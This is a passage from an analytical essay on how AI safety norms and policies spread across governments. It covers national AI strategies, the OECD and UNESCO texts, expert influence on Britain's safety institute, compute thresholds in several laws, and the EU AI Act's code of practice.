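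A government that copies a testing rule may therefore copy one that no longer works. For example, a law might cover only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computation, and miss a dangerous model that its developer trained more efficiently. This strengthens prediction 2, since some laws would be out of date before anyone enforced them. It weakens prediction 6, because UNESCO's advisers could recommend much the same science council for years, while an adviser on AI might recommend tests that are already outdated.

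Treaties can be more flexible than this. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, draw on Abbott and Snidal, who rate law as harder or softer by how precise it is, how strongly it binds, and whether a third party interprets and implements it. A treaty could firmly oblige states to test models but leave the choice of tests to a technical body. The Montreal Protocol works somewhat like this. Its members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds all of them without new ratification.

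Such a treaty would make prediction 5 more important, since the experts on the technical body would in effect write the rules. Rapid change should also keep officials uncertain, which Haas thinks favors expert influence. In Cross's summary, however, the experts on trade in services lost influence once they had persuaded governments to liberalize it. AI experts might keep their influence longer if AI keeps producing new problems.

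### Harms that have mostly not happened yet

AI already has victims, such as people scammed with cloned voices, but the severe harms that AI safety norms are meant to prevent mostly haven't happened yet. Keck and Sikkink's work implies that campaigns about such harms will struggle. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that norms against smoking may have become more powerful when people learned what secondhand smoke did to bystanders. By analogy, AI safety campaigns might have little effect for years and then gain support quickly after an accident with identifiable victims.

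This weakens the INGO half of prediction 3, because well-connected INGOs have less to publicize. It makes experts more important, since nobody else can describe in detail a disaster that hasn't happened, but it also makes their task harder. According to Cross's summary, experts are more persuasive when they have respected quantitative data and when the issue involves natural systems rather than social ones. Ozone scientists could measure the hole over Antarctica. AI researchers can measure how often a model succeeds at a hacking task, but they can't measure how likely somebody is to use the model to shut down a power grid, and they disagree about such estimates. Prediction 5's condition that experts agree may therefore seldom be met.

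The ban on blinding lasers shows that governments can agree to prohibit a weapon that has harmed few people, but it is weak evidence of what they would do about a technology they value highly.

A serious accident would also make the predictions harder to test. Governments would probably all act at once, whether they had many international ties or few, so a researcher might conclude that ties and advisers make no difference. The best test of predictions 3 and 6 is therefore what governments did before any such accident.

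### Testing a technology is not giving it up

The weapons campaigns asked states to give up a weapon, but a government can adopt most AI safety norms while its developers keep building AI systems. So laws that require environmental impact assessments are a closer precedent than the mine ban.

Prediction 4 therefore applies to halts and caps, but states may set up testing bodies in the reverse order. States with AI developers may well go first, because they have models to test and companies they can ask for access. If they do, it won't show that the most capable states have accepted restraint. Whether they have will become clear only when a government's own testers find a model dangerous and the government has to decide whether to stop its release.

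## What comparisons of national AI strategies show

A national AI strategy sets out what a government wants from AI and how it plans to get it. A few officials and consultants can write one in several months, and a government that ignores its own strategy usually faces no penalty. Strategies are therefore evidence that governments have adopted a norm's wording, which is the shallowest level of uptake. But they are the best place to look for diffusion, because they are the only kind of AI policy that about half the world's states have adopted.

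### How fast strategies spread

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for national AI strategies in 205 UN member and non-member states. Canada published the first in 2017, and China and Finland followed the same year. The number of countries with a strategy rose to 49 by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022, and 95 by the end of 2025. Another 30 strategies were in progress.

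AI strategies have spread faster than national science bodies, which took about twenty years to go from 14 countries to 89. But writing a strategy costs less than setting up a science body, and there are more states now. Cybersecurity strategies are a closer comparison. Kostyuk and Sidorova (2024) count 17 countries that had one by the end of 2010 and another 80 that adopted one over the next eight years. AI strategies have spread at about the same pace, which suggests that governments now readily write this kind of document, whatever the technology.

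Faveri and Bhasin think that publication sped up, particularly after 2020, but their totals don't show this. Forty-nine countries published a first strategy in the four years to 2020 and 46 in the five years after. The hazard, meaning the yearly rate of first publication among countries still without a strategy, was about 7 percent in both periods, whereas a norm cascade should make it rise. A flat hazard doesn't rule out growing pressure, though. The keenest governments act first, and the more reluctant ones that remained might have acted more slowly without that pressure.

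The totals are also less exact than they look. Faveri and Bhasin list Vietnam's strategy as in progress, although Vietnam approved one in January 2021. They also list New Zealand's as in progress and record none for Malawi or Moldova, but Antoine and Chalmers analyzed strategies from all three in *How countries write their AI futures*.

### What the strategies have in common

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national strategies in two readings, first listing the recurring goals, approaches and principles, then marking which of these each document contained.

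| Item | Strategies out of 74 |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human dignity, or diversity and inclusion | Fewer than 35 each |
| Public consultation, or a focus on legislation and regulation | Fewer than 30 each |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

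The figure for leadership fits world polity theory well, since most of these countries have no prospect of leading in AI. But the category also includes regional leadership and general mentions of innovation, so the 59 governments counted may not expect to overtake other countries.

The table shows that the strategies are alike, but not that they have converged. Faveri and Bhasin define convergence as movement from different starting points toward a common one. The goals of leadership and national capacity appeared in every year from 2017, so the strategies were similar on those points from the beginning. Explainability and reliability are better candidates for convergence, because more strategies mentioned them after 2020. That trend is still uncertain, because Faveri and Bhasin plotted the number of mentions per year, and 18 of the strategies date from 2019 but only three from 2017. They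 acknowledge the problem and say that each year has too few strategies for percentages to be reliable.

Faveri and Bhasin's sample also leaves out strategies that were not in English. They report 11 such strategies, but their appendix marks 20 countries' strategies as written in other languages, including those of Argentina, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Uruguay. We can therefore learn little about Latin America from the table. They also coded updated versions as separate strategies, so a country that revised its strategy can count more than once.

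Faveri and Bhasin worry about "ethics washing," in which governments adopt ethical language without following through. Few governments have made their follow-through easy to check. *Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) found that only nine countries' strategies used indicators to monitor progress or planned to define some.

### Where safety appears

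Faveri and Bhasin's list includes "ensure safety and security," "safe and responsible AI" and "addresses safety and ethical risks," but they don't report how many strategies contained each. No item specifically mentions testing models before release, reporting incidents or founding a state testing body. Since they built the list from what they read, these measures were probably not common themes, although a broad item could include a few cases.

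Counting mentions would also treat very different statements alike. In its 2021 strategy, the British government said it took seriously the long-term risk of an artificial general intelligence whose aims did not match people's. A coder who marks only whether a topic appears would record that statement the same way as a line about safe chatbots in public offices.

Faveri and Bhasin note that recent strategies give more weight to safety frameworks, and they suggest adding these to the list in future work. Antoine and Chalmers scored strategies on eight themes, and Radu (2026), in *Charting the AI Landscape*, compared them on eight "pillars." Both lists include ethics and regulation but, like Faveri and Bhasin's, have no category for safety. The prediction that AI safety language would reach the official documents of a hundred states within ten years can't be checked yet. Nearly a hundred states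 have a suitable document, but none of these researchers has counted how many mention safety in the relevant sense.

### Three regional strategies

Faveri and Bhasin compared national AI strategies with regional texts on AI from the African Union (AU), the European Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries. They found the closest match in Africa, where national and AU texts both emphasize growth, education, research, ethical use and data protection. Only two goals in the national strategies were missing from the AU's. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with little AI expertise used the AU strategy as a template.

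The AU's AI strategy may have influenced Kenya's, which was published in 2025. But Mauritius (2018), Egypt (2021) and Rwanda (2023) published theirs before the AU adopted its strategy in July 2024. The AU's drafters may have learned from these countries, or the drafters and the countries may have used the same outside sources.

The EU comparison has the same problem in a stronger form. The regional text that Faveri and Bhasin coded, the AI Continent Action Plan, dates from 2025, and nearly all the members' strategies are older, so similarities between them don't show that members followed the plan. The strategies matched it well on skills, competitiveness and regulation, but many gave less attention to diversity and inclusion.

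The evidence of EU influence is stronger on whether members wrote a strategy at all. Singh, Dua and Shehu report in *Diffusion of Power and Multiplexed Governance* that the EU asked every member to draft an AI policy in 2019, which was also the year with the most strategies in Faveri and Bhasin's sample. All 27 EU members appear on Faveri and Bhasin's list of countries with a published strategy, compared with fewer than two in five of the other states. Wealth explains part of this difference, and Finland and France had acted before the request. Still, the request is the clearest case of international pressure in the record, and it came from an IGO with legal authority over its members, not from an NGO or expert network.

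Nordic and Baltic ministers issued a joint declaration on AI in May 2018, before most of their governments had a strategy. The region is therefore a good test of whether an early regional text is enough to make national strategies alike. Faveri and Bhasin found that the national strategies shared the declaration's broad ethical and democratic values but differed from it on many goals and methods. They think the declaration was too abstract to guide governments.

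### Studies that group countries differently

J.P. Singh's team at George Mason University studies national AI policies using topic modeling, a statistical method that finds sets of words that tend to occur together. *Unpacking the ‘AI wardrobe’* compares these policies to outfits because governments choose from a common stock of items, such as research, skills and data rules, and combine them differently. The team found an EU cluster, an East Asian one, a Commonwealth and English-speaking one, and an Ibero-American one that groups Spain and Portugal with Latin America. The team hypothesizes that governments learn from each other along old colonial and linguistic lines.

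The later paper by Singh and colleagues covers 53 countries, the EU and six UN or UN-associated organizations. Because topic modeling results depend on settings the researcher chooses, they ran thousands of models and merged the results into 18 topics. China, the United States and Canada each had a topic largely to themselves. The EU shared one with most of its members, and the World Bank shared one with several developing countries. UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the other UN bodies mostly used topics of their own. Singh and colleagues conclude that top-down norm diffusion by the UN or other international organizations is "not apparent" in the plans.

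Antoine and Chalmers, by contrast, found no European or Chinese bloc. They scored the latest strategies of 56 countries by meaning rather than by particular words. Germany and France fell into one cluster with Saudi Arabia and South Korea, while Italy, Denmark and Sweden fell into another with the United States, Brazil and Bangladesh. China's cluster included India, Japan and Estonia. *The quest for national AI success across the globe* describes an earlier study that also found few similarities among culturally similar countries.

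The methods probably explain much of the conflict. The word "axis," or *eje*, which Spanish-speaking officials often use for a policy priority, helps mark Singh's Latin American cluster. A topic model will classify two governments that write about "axes" as similar even if one cares mostly about exports and the other about schools. Antoine and Chalmers would separate them by priorities, but would miss the shared phrasing that might show that one had read the other's text. The choice of document matters too. Antoine and Chalmers used the 2025 American action plan, and they say the administration's March 2026 legislative recommendations would put the country elsewhere on their map.

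The way Singh and colleagues selected and combined documents weakens their negative finding about international organizations. They merged each organization's documents into one text, and UNESCO's included a good deal on journalism, gender and the media. A government could copy UNESCO's ethical principles into one chapter of its strategy, and the strategy could still share little vocabulary with the merged text. The study also left out the OECD, whose AI principles are probably the best known.

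Radu closely read AI strategies from 25 countries, without using a statistical model. She found that most follow a "pro-innovation paradigm", in which governments help firms and bring AI into public services. A minority of the countries want to lead in setting standards, while most defer to existing international ones. If most do defer, governments may take their rules from international bodies without repeating those bodies' language in their strategies.

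### Who drafted the OECD and UNESCO texts

In 2018 the OECD assembled more than fifty experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society. They met four times between September 2018 and February 2019 and proposed a set of principles, which government delegates then negotiated. The OECD's members and six other countries adopted the negotiated text in May 2019. Under its principles, AI should be fair, transparent, robust, secure and safe, and someone should be accountable for it. The text also includes recommendations that governments invest in research, build skills and cooperate internationally. A month later the G20, which includes China, Russia and India, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

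The OECD group was not an epistemic community in Haas's sense, because the OECD chose many of its members to represent different interests. Its members may have influenced the wording of the principles a great deal. Their influence on national strategies is harder to establish, since governments had promised research money and training before the principles existed, as Canada, China and Finland did in 2017. The OECD may have collected what early adopters were already doing and passed it on to later ones.

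UNESCO followed much the same procedure for AI as it had for bioethics. In March 2020 its Director-General appointed 24 experts to draft a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Governments negotiated the draft in 2021, and all 193 member states, which did not then include the United States, adopted it that November. Like the OECD's principles, the Recommendation is not binding, but it goes further than they do, for example by rejecting the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance.

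UNESCO then began promoting the text to governments, as it had promoted science councils. Gasser's *Navigating AI Governance as a Normative Field* describes the Recommendation as combining standard-setting with policy advice and capacity building. The main tool is the readiness assessment, which UNESCO introduced after adopting the Recommendation. A consultant, usually from the country being assessed, completes a long questionnaire on its laws, society, economy, education and infrastructure, consults officials and other groups, and writes a report recommending changes. UNESCO has started or finished assessments in dozens of countries.

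Chile was one of the first countries to complete an assessment, and it revised its national AI policy in 2024. The original policy dates from 2021, so UNESCO could have influenced only the revision. To show that it did, a researcher would need to know what changes Chilean officials had planned before the consultant reported.

### Whether anyone pushed developing countries

The conference abstract *The Missing Norm Champions* (2026) claims that AI policy spread through the developing world without any "push" or norm champions from international organizations. More than two dozen developing countries had published policies, and theories of diffusion usually predict that someone from the North promoted them. If so, this counts against both Finnemore's account of UNESCO as a teacher and the idea that INGOs carry norms to states.

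The dates support the claim for the first adopters. India and Mauritius published strategies in 2018, before the OECD adopted its AI principles. By the end of 2022, 68 countries had a strategy, but UNESCO had barely begun its assessments.

Later adopters could find advice more easily. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* reports that emerging economies accounted for more than half of the strategies newly adopted in 2024. By then the OECD and UNESCO texts were well known. The World Economic Forum, a foundation funded largely by big companies, had published a framework for writing a national AI strategy in 2019, and its *How countries can build an effective AI strategy* (2022) offered more guidance. *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a handbook that appears to come from the World Bank, includes a draft agenda for a workshop on the country's "mission and vision."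 It came out in December 2025, too late to inform the 95 strategies that Faveri and Bhasin found but in time for some of the 30 in progress.

Foreign governments, consultancies and an NGO also helped states prepare AI strategies. In 2018 the British embassy in Mexico funded a report by the consultancies Oxford Insights and C Minds on what a Mexican AI strategy should contain. Germany's development agency and The Future Society, an NGO that works on AI governance, helped Rwanda prepare the AI policy it adopted in 2023. Rwanda is the clearest case here of an NGO helping to draft a policy, but a donor government was also involved, as in Reimann's account of aid to NGOs.

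The phrase "without any push" is too strong. The same kind of topic modeling that the abstract relies on shows a topic shared by the World Bank and developing countries, which is at least a reason to look for influence there. Supporters of the claim could fairly reply that helping a government is different from pushing it, since a government that has already decided to write a strategy will naturally hire people who have written one before. The abstract may also be right that no organization did for AI what UNESCO did for science councils.

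Organizations can also influence governments without advising them. Oxford Insights ranks governments each year on how ready they are to use AI, and gives them credit for having a national strategy. A government can therefore move up the ranking by publishing one, even if it does nothing else.

### The missing test of INGO ties

A regression study could compare these explanations by testing whether countries with more INGO ties published strategies sooner. A short search found no such study, though one may exist. The Bennett School project *The politics of AI governance* is studying how AI policies spread, but its page gives no results. *Is a new world order taking shape in the age of AI?*, by Sadegh-Zadeh, Kello and colleagues, instead tests whether adopting a strategy leads to better digital government, and finds small and statistically uncertain effects.

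There are now just enough strategies for such a test. By the approximation used earlier for testing bodies, 95 adoptions and an estimated hazard ratio of 1.5 would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 1.0 to 2.2. But the EU asked all its members to write a strategy, and they also have many INGO ties, so the ties could appear to explain adoptions that the request caused. Excluding EU members would leave 68 adoptions and widen the interval to about 0.9 to 2.4, which would be consistent with no effect.

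The study would also need to count ties to IGOs separately and measure foreign help with drafting. Otherwise, researchers might credit Rwanda's ties to INGOs for a project that a German agency funded.

### Similar texts with different causes

If two governments both promise to fund AI research, train engineers and keep AI trustworthy, they may have followed the OECD's advice or hired the same consultancy. Or their officials may have watched AI beat the world's best Go players in 2016 and 2017 and separately reached the obvious conclusion that their countries needed more engineers.

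Evidence from before a strategy was published would help tell these cases apart, which better measures of similarity can't do. Such evidence could include earlier drafts, consultants' contracts, or the comments that an international organization sent to a ministry. Finnemore had documents like these for Lebanon's science council. Gasser describes a great deal of exchange among policymakers at conferences, in committees and on informal calls, and most of it leaves no trace in a published strategy.

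Even if expert groups were shown to be the source of the ethical language in 68 strategies, this would not prove that an AI safety norm had spread. Privacy, transparency and trust appear most consistently under "ethical use", and Faveri and Bhasin's example from Nigeria is a commitment to responsible data practices. A government can promise ethical AI without expecting anyone to check, before a model is released, whether it can help someone attack a power grid. A company could skip that check and still respect every user's privacy and explain how its model works.

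## Tracing AI safety experts' influence on governments

National AI strategies rarely show who suggested their wording. Influence is easier to trace for a few safety measures that governments adopted from 2023 onward, because some of the experts who had proposed them then advised governments or took jobs there. But those governments also had other reasons to act. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had alarmed the public, AI companies were lobbying, and the United States and China were competing over the technology.

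A claim that experts influenced a policy can be graded as shown, plausible or unsupported. It is *shown* if experts published a design before the decision, identifiable people took that design into government, and rival explanations fit the result less well. It is *plausible* if experts had the idea and the access but a rival explanation fits about as well. It is *unsupported* if the policy merely resembles what experts wanted.

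### Whether AI safety researchers form an epistemic community

Haas defines an epistemic community as a group that shares values, causal beliefs, standards of evidence and a policy aim. Ahmed and colleagues argued in 2024 that AI safety researchers form an epistemic community, after studying their web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarizes the study's findings, including close-knit networks, shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with outsized influence on policy. But Ahmed and colleagues used a looser definition that requires only shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, so Haas's other criteria need checking separately.

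Shared values is the criterion the community meets best. Many members came to the field through effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, or longtermism, the view that the far future has great moral importance. They give high priority to preventing human extinction.

They also share the causal belief that very capable AI could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe, but they disagree about how likely this is. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* contrasts two founders of the field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the outcome could be extremely good or extremely bad, while the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky expects any superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone.

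AI safety experts share only some policy aims. In March 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Other safety researchers worked at the companies that would have had to pause. Both groups could support testing models for dangerous abilities, which may be why that proposal got furthest.

AI safety experts are weakest on standards of evidence. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual community outside academia. Many of their arguments first appeared on forums, without peer review. No experiment can show whether a superintelligence would escape control, but this alone doesn't disqualify the researchers, since the nuclear strategists Adler studied couldn't test their theory either. Model evaluations now provide more ordinary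 evidence, but researchers still disagree about what a test result implies about a future disaster.

AI safety experts also disagree about what their field covers. On a simple view, it covers any research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this view conflicts with the way many people in the field talk, since they tend to define AI safety by catastrophic risks from future systems. A study of racial bias in hiring software is AI safety research on the simple view, but on the narrower one it belongs to AI ethics, which has its own conferences and experts.

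Roytburg and Miller measured the division between AI safety and AI ethics research in 6,442 papers from twelve AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these papers, 2,874 used only safety terms and 2,959 used only ethics terms. They report that 83.1 percent of collaborations were between researchers on the same side, and that 5 percent of papers provided more than 85 percent of the connections between the two sides.

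The division is probably less sharp than those figures suggest. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the sample, 51 percent used terms from both sides. The researchers also chose the keywords by hand, and co-authorship shows who works together but not whether they agree about policy.

Ethics researchers, however, often argue that attention to extinction risk diverts money and talent from helping people whom AI is already harming. Some engineers reply that demands for justice are too vague to build into a model. A minister who asked AI experts for advice in 2023 could therefore have received quite different answers depending on whom they asked. Safety researchers come close to being an epistemic community, but they have a rival community, and a government that listened to one was partly choosing which problem to work on.

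### Money and government posts

The community was also unusually well funded. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried financed the Future Fund, which gave grants to many AI safety projects until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that November. The more lasting funder has been Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

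One of Open Philanthropy's largest grantees was the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University that Jason Matheny founded. It received $97 million between 2019 and 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university. Matheny then became head of RAND, a large research organization that works mainly for the US government.

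Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, an AI company that later supported some of the policies Buchanan worked on. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff." The newspaper accepts that donors often choose people who already agree with them, so the grants don't show that Moskovitz directed anyone's advice.

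Shared funding makes agreement among experts less informative. If one foundation pays for three institutes that all recommend the same rule, an official hasn't received three fully independent opinions. The foundation may have chosen the institutes because they thought alike.

The careers of Matheny and Buchanan fit Haas's emphasis on experts who take government posts. But the Examiner's documents come from Matheny's time in the White House, which ended sixteen months before President Biden signed his main order on AI. The documents show much more about how experts entered the government than about what those experts changed.

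### Britain's summit and testing institute

The evidence for a policy change is better in Britain. UKTN's *Government AI taskforce appoints new members and rebrands* (2023) reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, with £100 million. At first the government presented it largely as a way to build British AI capability and encourage the use of safe models. By September it had become the Frontier AI Taskforce, and its job was to evaluate the dangers of the most capable models. In November Britain hosted an AI safety summit on the same theme at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

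Experts had proposed something similar before the change. In 2021 Jess Whittlestone, a policy researcher, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, urged governments to build their own capacity to measure AI systems. In May 2023 they and 19 others published *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, which called for testing models for dangerous abilities, including by outside evaluators. Their co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, and Paul Christiano, who had led safety research at OpenAI.

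Several of those authors were soon helping the government. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) listed Bengio and Christiano on its advisory board and announced that a third author, Divya Siddarth, would join on secondment. Its second report, from October, listed a fourth, Jade Leung, as a new recruit.

The first report also shows how little expertise the government had of its own. When the taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the responsible department employed one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate. Hogarth credited him with having "materially influenced" Britain's safety efforts. Hogarth then hired people from safety groups such as Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). To assess risks before the summit, he turned to ARC Evals, a nonprofit set up by Christiano's organization. ARC Evals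 had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release.

A government replaced its plan with one that experts had already published, and some of those experts helped carry it out. This is close to the best evidence of influence that such a case could offer.

Public alarm explains the timing better than the design. Voters in many countries worried about ChatGPT, but most governments didn't respond by hiring people to test whether models could hack or deceive. Alarm could equally have led to rules on jobs or disinformation. More than a hundred unions, campaign groups and experts complained just before the summit that its focus on distant dangers left out the people AI was already affecting. The taskforce did recruit Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on social harms, but the main agenda remained frontier risk.

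Companies' influence is harder to separate from that of experts. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in May 2023. TIME reports that Matt Clifford, who helped design the taskforce that spring, was on first-name terms with the leaders of the top AI firms. The companies had promised the taskforce access to their models, without which it could have tested very little. Many of the experts, including several who co-wrote the May paper, worked for these companies or had recently done so. Britain made the testing voluntary, which burdened the companies much less than a legal duty would have.

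The evidence therefore shows that experts influenced the taskforce's new purpose and the institute's design. It is plausible that Britain would not have held a summit without them, but this is not established, because Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI and the companies were willing to attend.

The United States announced its own institute at the time of the summit. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) notes that the American institute recruited Christiano and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, another well-known safety researcher. In a discussion recorded in *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025), researchers who study how AI affects behavior credited the safety community with the growing number of institutes and summits. They thought it had succeeded because it offered officials specific steps and tests with measurable results. But they hoped to copy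 the strategy and weren't testing whether it had worked, so their opinion adds little to the documentary evidence.

### From expert papers to compute thresholds

*Compute* is the amount of calculation used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A compute threshold applies a rule to every model trained with more than a fixed number of these operations. Regulators find a threshold convenient because developers can estimate the number before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

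| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Main consequence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training and safety tests | Rescinded January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | 10^25 | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | Law |
| California Senate Bill 1047, 2024 | 10^26, with a minimum training cost | Adopt safety measures before training | Vetoed |
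| South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed December 2024 | 10^26, set later by decree | Identify and reduce risks | Law |
| California Senate Bill 53, 2025 | 10^26 | Large developers publish safety frameworks, report incidents | Law |

The European threshold is a tenth of the others. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which would put it above the European threshold but at a fifth of the American one. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024.

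Their paper is one of the best-known defenses of thresholds, which they see as a first filter for deciding which models need closer scrutiny. It came out after the American order and the European agreement, so it can't have inspired either, but earlier work could have. In 2020 Buchanan argued in a CSET paper that control over computing hardware gave governments a way to influence AI. In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues discussed training compute as one way to decide which models a regulator should cover.

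RAND's role in the American order is the most direct link to officials, although the main description of it comes from an opponent. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), its senior Republican, Ted Cruz, accused RAND of playing an "outsized role" in drafting the order. He cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, particularly for section 4, which contains the threshold. Matheny had acknowledged that RAND helped, and RAND's spokesperson described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

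Cruz also pointed out that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had given Congress. But Alstott testified on 19 September 2023, less than six weeks before Biden signed the order on 30 October. If RAND was already helping with the order when he testified, he may have been recommending what he knew the draft contained. Cruz's evidence that RAND took part is stronger than his explanation of why it did, since he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies and used the letter to accuse the administration of planning to censor speech.

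Competition with China is one of three rival explanations for the threshold. In October 2022 the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Buchanan helped design, so American officials already thought of compute as something to measure and control. The order would also have required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained powerful models. The second explanation is company influence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told senators in May 2023 that compute would be the easiest way to decide which models needed a license. The third is convenience, since officials might have looked for something they could count even if they had never spoken to a safety researcher. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) calls thresholds an "easy" solution and suggests that more countries may adopt them for this reason.

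More than one community shaped the order as a whole. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes it as mixing several ideas of safety, with concerns ranging from civil rights and job losses to biological weapons. Experts helped write the section on frontier models, but the record doesn't show whether the order would have included the threshold without them.

The link to AI safety experts is less direct in the European Union. The Commission, the EU's executive, explained its compute threshold by saying that it covered the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The companies hadn't published how much compute they used, so officials needed outside estimates to know which models a threshold would cover. This gave experts influence over the details, but many kinds of expert could have provided the estimates.

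South Korea chose the American threshold of 10^26, which is some evidence of copying, because nothing about the risks requires that exact number. It issued its decree after President Trump had rescinded the American order that had made the number well known. But a Korean official could have taken the threshold from Washington or California without consulting any safety researcher. The government may also have liked a high threshold because few, if any, Korean models would cross it. Without drafts or testimony from Seoul, the claim that experts brought the threshold to South Korea is unsupported.

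Experts had another chance to influence California's rules after the governor vetoed the first bill and asked a group of academics to advise him. In their draft report, the academics preferred compute thresholds to rules based on the size of the developer, and LawAI, a legal research institute, supported that preference. The second law uses a compute threshold and, for its heavier duties, a revenue threshold as well.

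Experts plausibly influenced the use of compute thresholds across these cases. The thresholds share a weakness because, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, regulators rely on figures that developers report themselves.

### Duties on general-purpose models in the European Union

The European Commission's original proposal for the EU AI Act, published in April 2021, had no such threshold. It regulated uses of AI, such as software that selects job applicants, and contained little about models that can serve many purposes. In August 2021, the Future of Life Institute, an NGO that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, argued that the law should also cover general-purpose systems.

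The member states added provisions on them to their common position, which they adopted on 6 December 2022. Public alarm about ChatGPT can't explain this step, because ChatGPT had come out only six days earlier and earlier drafts had already included similar provisions. Alarm better explains the changes made in 2023. The European Parliament proposed stricter duties for the models themselves, and the final agreement that December added a special category for models with "systemic risk," meaning risks serious enough to affect society widely.

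Companies mostly tried to weaken these rules. In 2022 OpenAI argued to EU officials that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties on general-purpose models and asked for codes of conduct instead, after lobbying by European developers, including France's Mistral. The duties survived, so company lobbying poorly explains why they exist. It may explain why the strictest ones apply only above a threshold that few European models were likely to reach.

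The claim that safety experts caused the duties is plausible, but it is also hard to credit them alone. In April 2023 more than fifty researchers, many of them working on AI ethics, signed a policy brief by the AI Now Institute that asked the EU to cover general-purpose models. Safety and ethics researchers disagreed about which harms mattered most but wanted much the same change to the law. Politicians also had their own reason to act, since a law on AI that ignored ChatGPT would have looked obsolete before it took effect.

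Experts had much more control over the code of practice, which explains how a company can comply. In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office chose 13 independent experts to lead the drafting in four working groups. Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Rajkumar, formerly the lone researcher in the British department, was a vice-chair. Anderljung was a vice-chair of the group on how companies should manage risk internally. Nearly a thousand people and organizations took part in the wider process, and the experts published the final text in July 2025.

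Under the safety chapter, developers of the riskiest models are to write a safety framework, evaluate their models and decide in advance which levels of risk are unacceptable. ARC Evals and several companies had published similar ideas in 2023. The code lists four risks that these developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an earlier draft, the experts had moved large-scale discrimination to a list of risks that companies need only consider, which disappointed many civil rights groups.

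The arrangement resembles UNESCO's bioethics committee. The AI Office appointed the chairs, the Act limited what they could require, and model developers met with them in separate workshops. Officials probably also found it useful to have a Turing Award winner, rather than a civil servant, ask companies for more tests. Within those limits, the experts did influence the code's content, because they wrote it. The drafts are public, so a researcher could compare each change with the comments that companies and NGOs sent, which is not possible for most of UNESCO's science councils.

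### Scientists' dialogues and China's safety association

In China, scientists have had more room than foreign NGOs to promote AI safety norms. The Carnegie Endowment reported in 2024 that views on safety in China's AI community had changed significantly over two years. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces how the China AI Safety and Development Association came about, using dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents.

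Some Chinese scientists began worrying about catastrophic risks from AI in the late 2010s, before Britain or the United States had an AI safety institute that China could imitate. In 2021 an advisory body to the science ministry, chaired by the policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. But the government wrote its own rules on algorithms, deepfakes and chatbots mostly to control information it considered politically harmful.

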